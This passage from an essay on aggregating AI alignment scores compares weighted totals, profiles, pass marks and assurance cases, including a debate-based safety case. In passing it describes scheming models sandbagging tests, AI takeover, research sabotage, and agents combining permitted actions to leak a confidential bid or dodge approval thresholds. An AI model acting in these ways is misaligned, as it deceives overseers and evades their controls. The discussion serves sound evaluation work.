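P's lead in the first row is fragile. If corrigibility has weight w and the other two parts share the rest, then

P − Q = 0.20 × (1 − w) − 0.35 × w = 0.20 − 0.55w

P scores higher than Q only if w is below 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. Equal weights give w = 0.33. If the supplier of P published totals using w = 0.33 and the supplier of Q used w = 0.37, each supplier's product would score higher in its own comparison, even though both had done the arithmetic correctly.

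Ranking systems by their lowest score would put one that scored 1, 1 and 0.74 below Q, even though the rule looks more cautious. The rule also treats 0.75 for honesty as equal to 0.75 for corrigibility, but easy requests can inflate a corrigibility score. If, for every original request, an evaluator adds three that both systems accept, P's corrigibility rises to 0.85 and Q's to about 0.94. P then ranks higher because its lowest score is 0.85 and Q's is 0.75, although neither system has changed.

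None of these rules takes into account how the parts work together. Corrigibility matters most when a system is pursuing the wrong goal, because someone then needs to stop it. Suppose, for simplicity, that each score is a success rate and that failures are independent. The share of tasks in which a system pursues the wrong goal and also resists correction is

(1 − goal fidelity) × (1 − corrigibility)

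This is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, for P and 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, for Q, so P appears safer despite its poor corrigibility. But that result depends on the goal fidelity scores being accurate. If the evaluator overlooked a rival goal and the true figure is 0.5 for both systems, the shares become 30% for P and 12.5% for Q. Corrigibility partly protects against mistakes in the other measures, so its proper weight depends on how much the buyer trusts them.

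### Who would choose the weights

Different groups would choose different weights. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) uses an earlier survey in which AI practitioners and a representative sample of Americans picked the five most important values for AI from a list of 12. Both groups chose privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, but the practitioners also chose fairness, while the public chose performance.

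Asking an AI model to choose wouldn't be neutral either. The eight most consistent models that Yamani and colleagues tested picked the same five values as the practitioners, but these models' rankings of concrete software requirements often didn't match the values they had picked.

Raza and colleagues set no default weights, because the right ones depend on the context. Anyone who needs a total for a particular decision has to declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. This rule would stop the suppliers of P and Q from choosing weights to suit their results. It doesn't settle whose interests should count, which a company and its customers may well disagree about.

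### Whether the parts conflict

Weights can't help if the parts are incompatible. Jha and colleagues make an argument of this kind about their three ideals of alignment, which are task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance:

1. The ideals respond to different dangers. Some harm comes from systems that do a task badly, and some from systems that are very good at something they shouldn't be doing.
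2. Making a system more competent can reduce the first kind of harm and increase the second.
3. Progress on one ideal can therefore set back another.
4. So no single ideal of alignment can unify them.

For example, a model that makes up fewer facts spreads less misinformation, which is progress on social judiciousness. But it is also more competent, and researchers who worry about takeover may not want greater competence without specific countermeasures. Similarly, developers might reduce sycophancy by giving a model better access to facts so that it can contradict its users. The model might then understand its own situation better, which would help a scheming model deliberately underperform on tests. Developers would also gain more power to override what users believe.

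Ordinary quality models contain trade-offs too. A payroll program that asks for a password every five minutes is more secure but less usable, and engineers still specify both characteristics and let the buyer choose a balance. This is a good reply to step 4. The examples show only that one change can have both good and bad effects, which doesn't rule out a system that does well on all three ideals. Hardly anyone wants a model to make up facts, even among people who worry about what a more competent model might do.

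The comparison with passwords fails when someone has to choose the balance. The payroll office is harmed by both lost time and break-ins, and it can change the setting next month. Jha and colleagues note that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give takeover avoidance a low priority must consider a takeover implausible. Its weight would therefore depend on a forecast as well as a preference, and a mistake in setting it might be impossible to reverse.

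Jha and colleagues also consider the milder objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice, and reply that they have found no positive argument for this. OpenAI's study of beneficial traits provides some evidence for the objection. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded the fifteen traits. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly worse on only 3. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Evidently, many parts of alignment can improve together in current models. These results are little evidence about takeover avoidance, which concerns much more capable systems.

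Honesty, corrigibility and goal fidelity can also conflict, but careful definitions remove some of the conflicts. If an operator gives a purchasing agent a new goal, corrigibility requires the agent to accept it, while goal fidelity seems to require the agent to keep the old one. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by measuring fidelity to the latest authorised goal.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

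Many AI products consist of several agents, and agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose a company has one agent that reads suppliers' confidential bids but can't contact anyone outside, and another that emails suppliers but can't open the bids. The first writes the lowest bid in a shared note, and the second quotes it in an email to a competitor. Each agent does only what it is allowed to do, but together they leak a confidential bid. A single agent can also get around a rule through individually permitted actions, such as splitting a £50,000 contract into six orders that each fall below the £10,000 threshold for approval.

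Ji and colleagues list such collectively harmful behaviour among the forms of misalignment, but it is easy to miss when counting unsafe actions. For groups of agents, Raza and colleagues define an unsafe-action rate as the share of all actions that violate a safety constraint. In the example of the bids, the rate is zero unless someone has written a constraint about the shared note. Raza and colleagues recommend examining the joint record of all the agents' actions and messages, but their measures for groups of agents are not yet in use. An evaluator has to test the assembled system because its safety doesn't follow from the scores of its agents.

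### Publishing the scores separately

The simplest alternative to a total is a profile, which lists the scores side by side. Raza and colleagues rate each of their eight dimensions from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) and report confidence intervals. If no suitable test exists for a dimension, they mark it "N/A" instead of 0. A profile would show P's weakness in corrigibility, which readers can't see from a total of 0.77.

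However, a profile ranks two systems only if one is at least as good as the other on every part, and neither P nor Q is. If scores on different parts were unrelated, one of two systems would be ahead on all three parts a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). With eight parts, this would happen less than 1% of the time (2 × ½⁸). Buyers therefore have to weigh the parts themselves more often as the profile becomes more detailed.

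Ratings can also mislead. On the default scale of Raza and colleagues, a success rate of 0.40 counts as "adequate", but few operators would call a stop button adequate if it failed 60% of the time. Raza and colleagues therefore add vetoes. If an agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, its oversight rating can't exceed 1. If 20% or more of its actions are unsafe, its safety rating is 0. This veto wouldn't apply to an agent with 19% unsafe actions, so the limits need as much justification as weights do.

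A profile can also show how good the evidence is. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) rate five aspects of trustworthiness from 1 to 4. The performance rating depends on how thoroughly people have investigated the system's performance, so a system that performs poorly can get a 4 if its performance is well understood. With a similar rating for P, a buyer could tell whether P's 0.95 for goal fidelity came from tests against ten rival goals or only one.

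### Pass marks

A buyer who has to decide can set a minimum for each part. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose five criteria that military AI systems should meet before deployment: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. They define a system as aligned if its objectives, behaviour and outputs agree with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders have set. For example, an AI system that controls a munition must respect no-strike zones. To pass, a system might have to complete extensive testing without violating certain constraints.

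Unlike a total, separate pass marks don't require a score of 0.75 to mean the same for honesty as for corrigibility, because an evaluator only checks whether each score reaches its own minimum. If the minimum is 0.70 for every part, Q passes and P fails, but if it is 0.80 for honesty, both fail. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a normative judgement. They also accept that an urgent need might justify deploying a system that only partly meets a criterion, though they think a low alignment score should sometimes rule this out.

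Adding more pass marks makes it more likely that a good system fails by bad luck. If such a system has an independent 10% chance of narrowly failing each test, it will fail at least one of three tests 27% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. Letting developers repeat failed tests would help, but it would also give bad systems more chances to pass.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is meant to explain why good scores should mean that a system is aligned, which neither a profile nor a set of pass marks does. It is a structured argument that a system meets a requirement in a particular setting. Its author divides the main claim into narrower claims, gives evidence for each and explains how the evidence supports it. Some of the evidence may be measures, but the assurance case itself isn't one, because it results in a claim that a reviewer accepts or rejects, not a value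 on a scale.

Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the main claim is that the agent won't sabotage this research. The argument relies on making the agent honest, not on containing a dishonest one. Developers train it through debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers and a judge decides which side wins. The argument has four main claims:

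1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest during use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The agent's results in debates are evidence for the first claim. An honesty measure could support the second claim, and also the third if the company repeats the measurement during use. The fourth depends on how much damage a mistake could do in that company, so honesty scores alone can't establish it.

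A reviewer could not assess the argument by adding up scores for these claims. If the second claim is false, better debating is no evidence of honesty, and might mean that the agent has learned to persuade the judge of falsehoods. A weighted total would still rise as debating improved, even though the argument had failed. A reviewer could put a number on the whole argument, but it would measure the reviewer's confidence rather than how aligned the agent is. For example, someone who is 90% sure of each claim should be at least 60% sure that all four are true, since the chances of error add up to at most 40%.

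The debate case is only a sketch, and Buhl and her co-authors identify research problems that remain to be solved before it could be convincing. Even a finished assurance case can be wrong, especially if the people writing it already believe that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had been fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Reviewers of an AI system therefore also need to see the evidence against the main claim, including any low scores that the people making the case consider unimportant.
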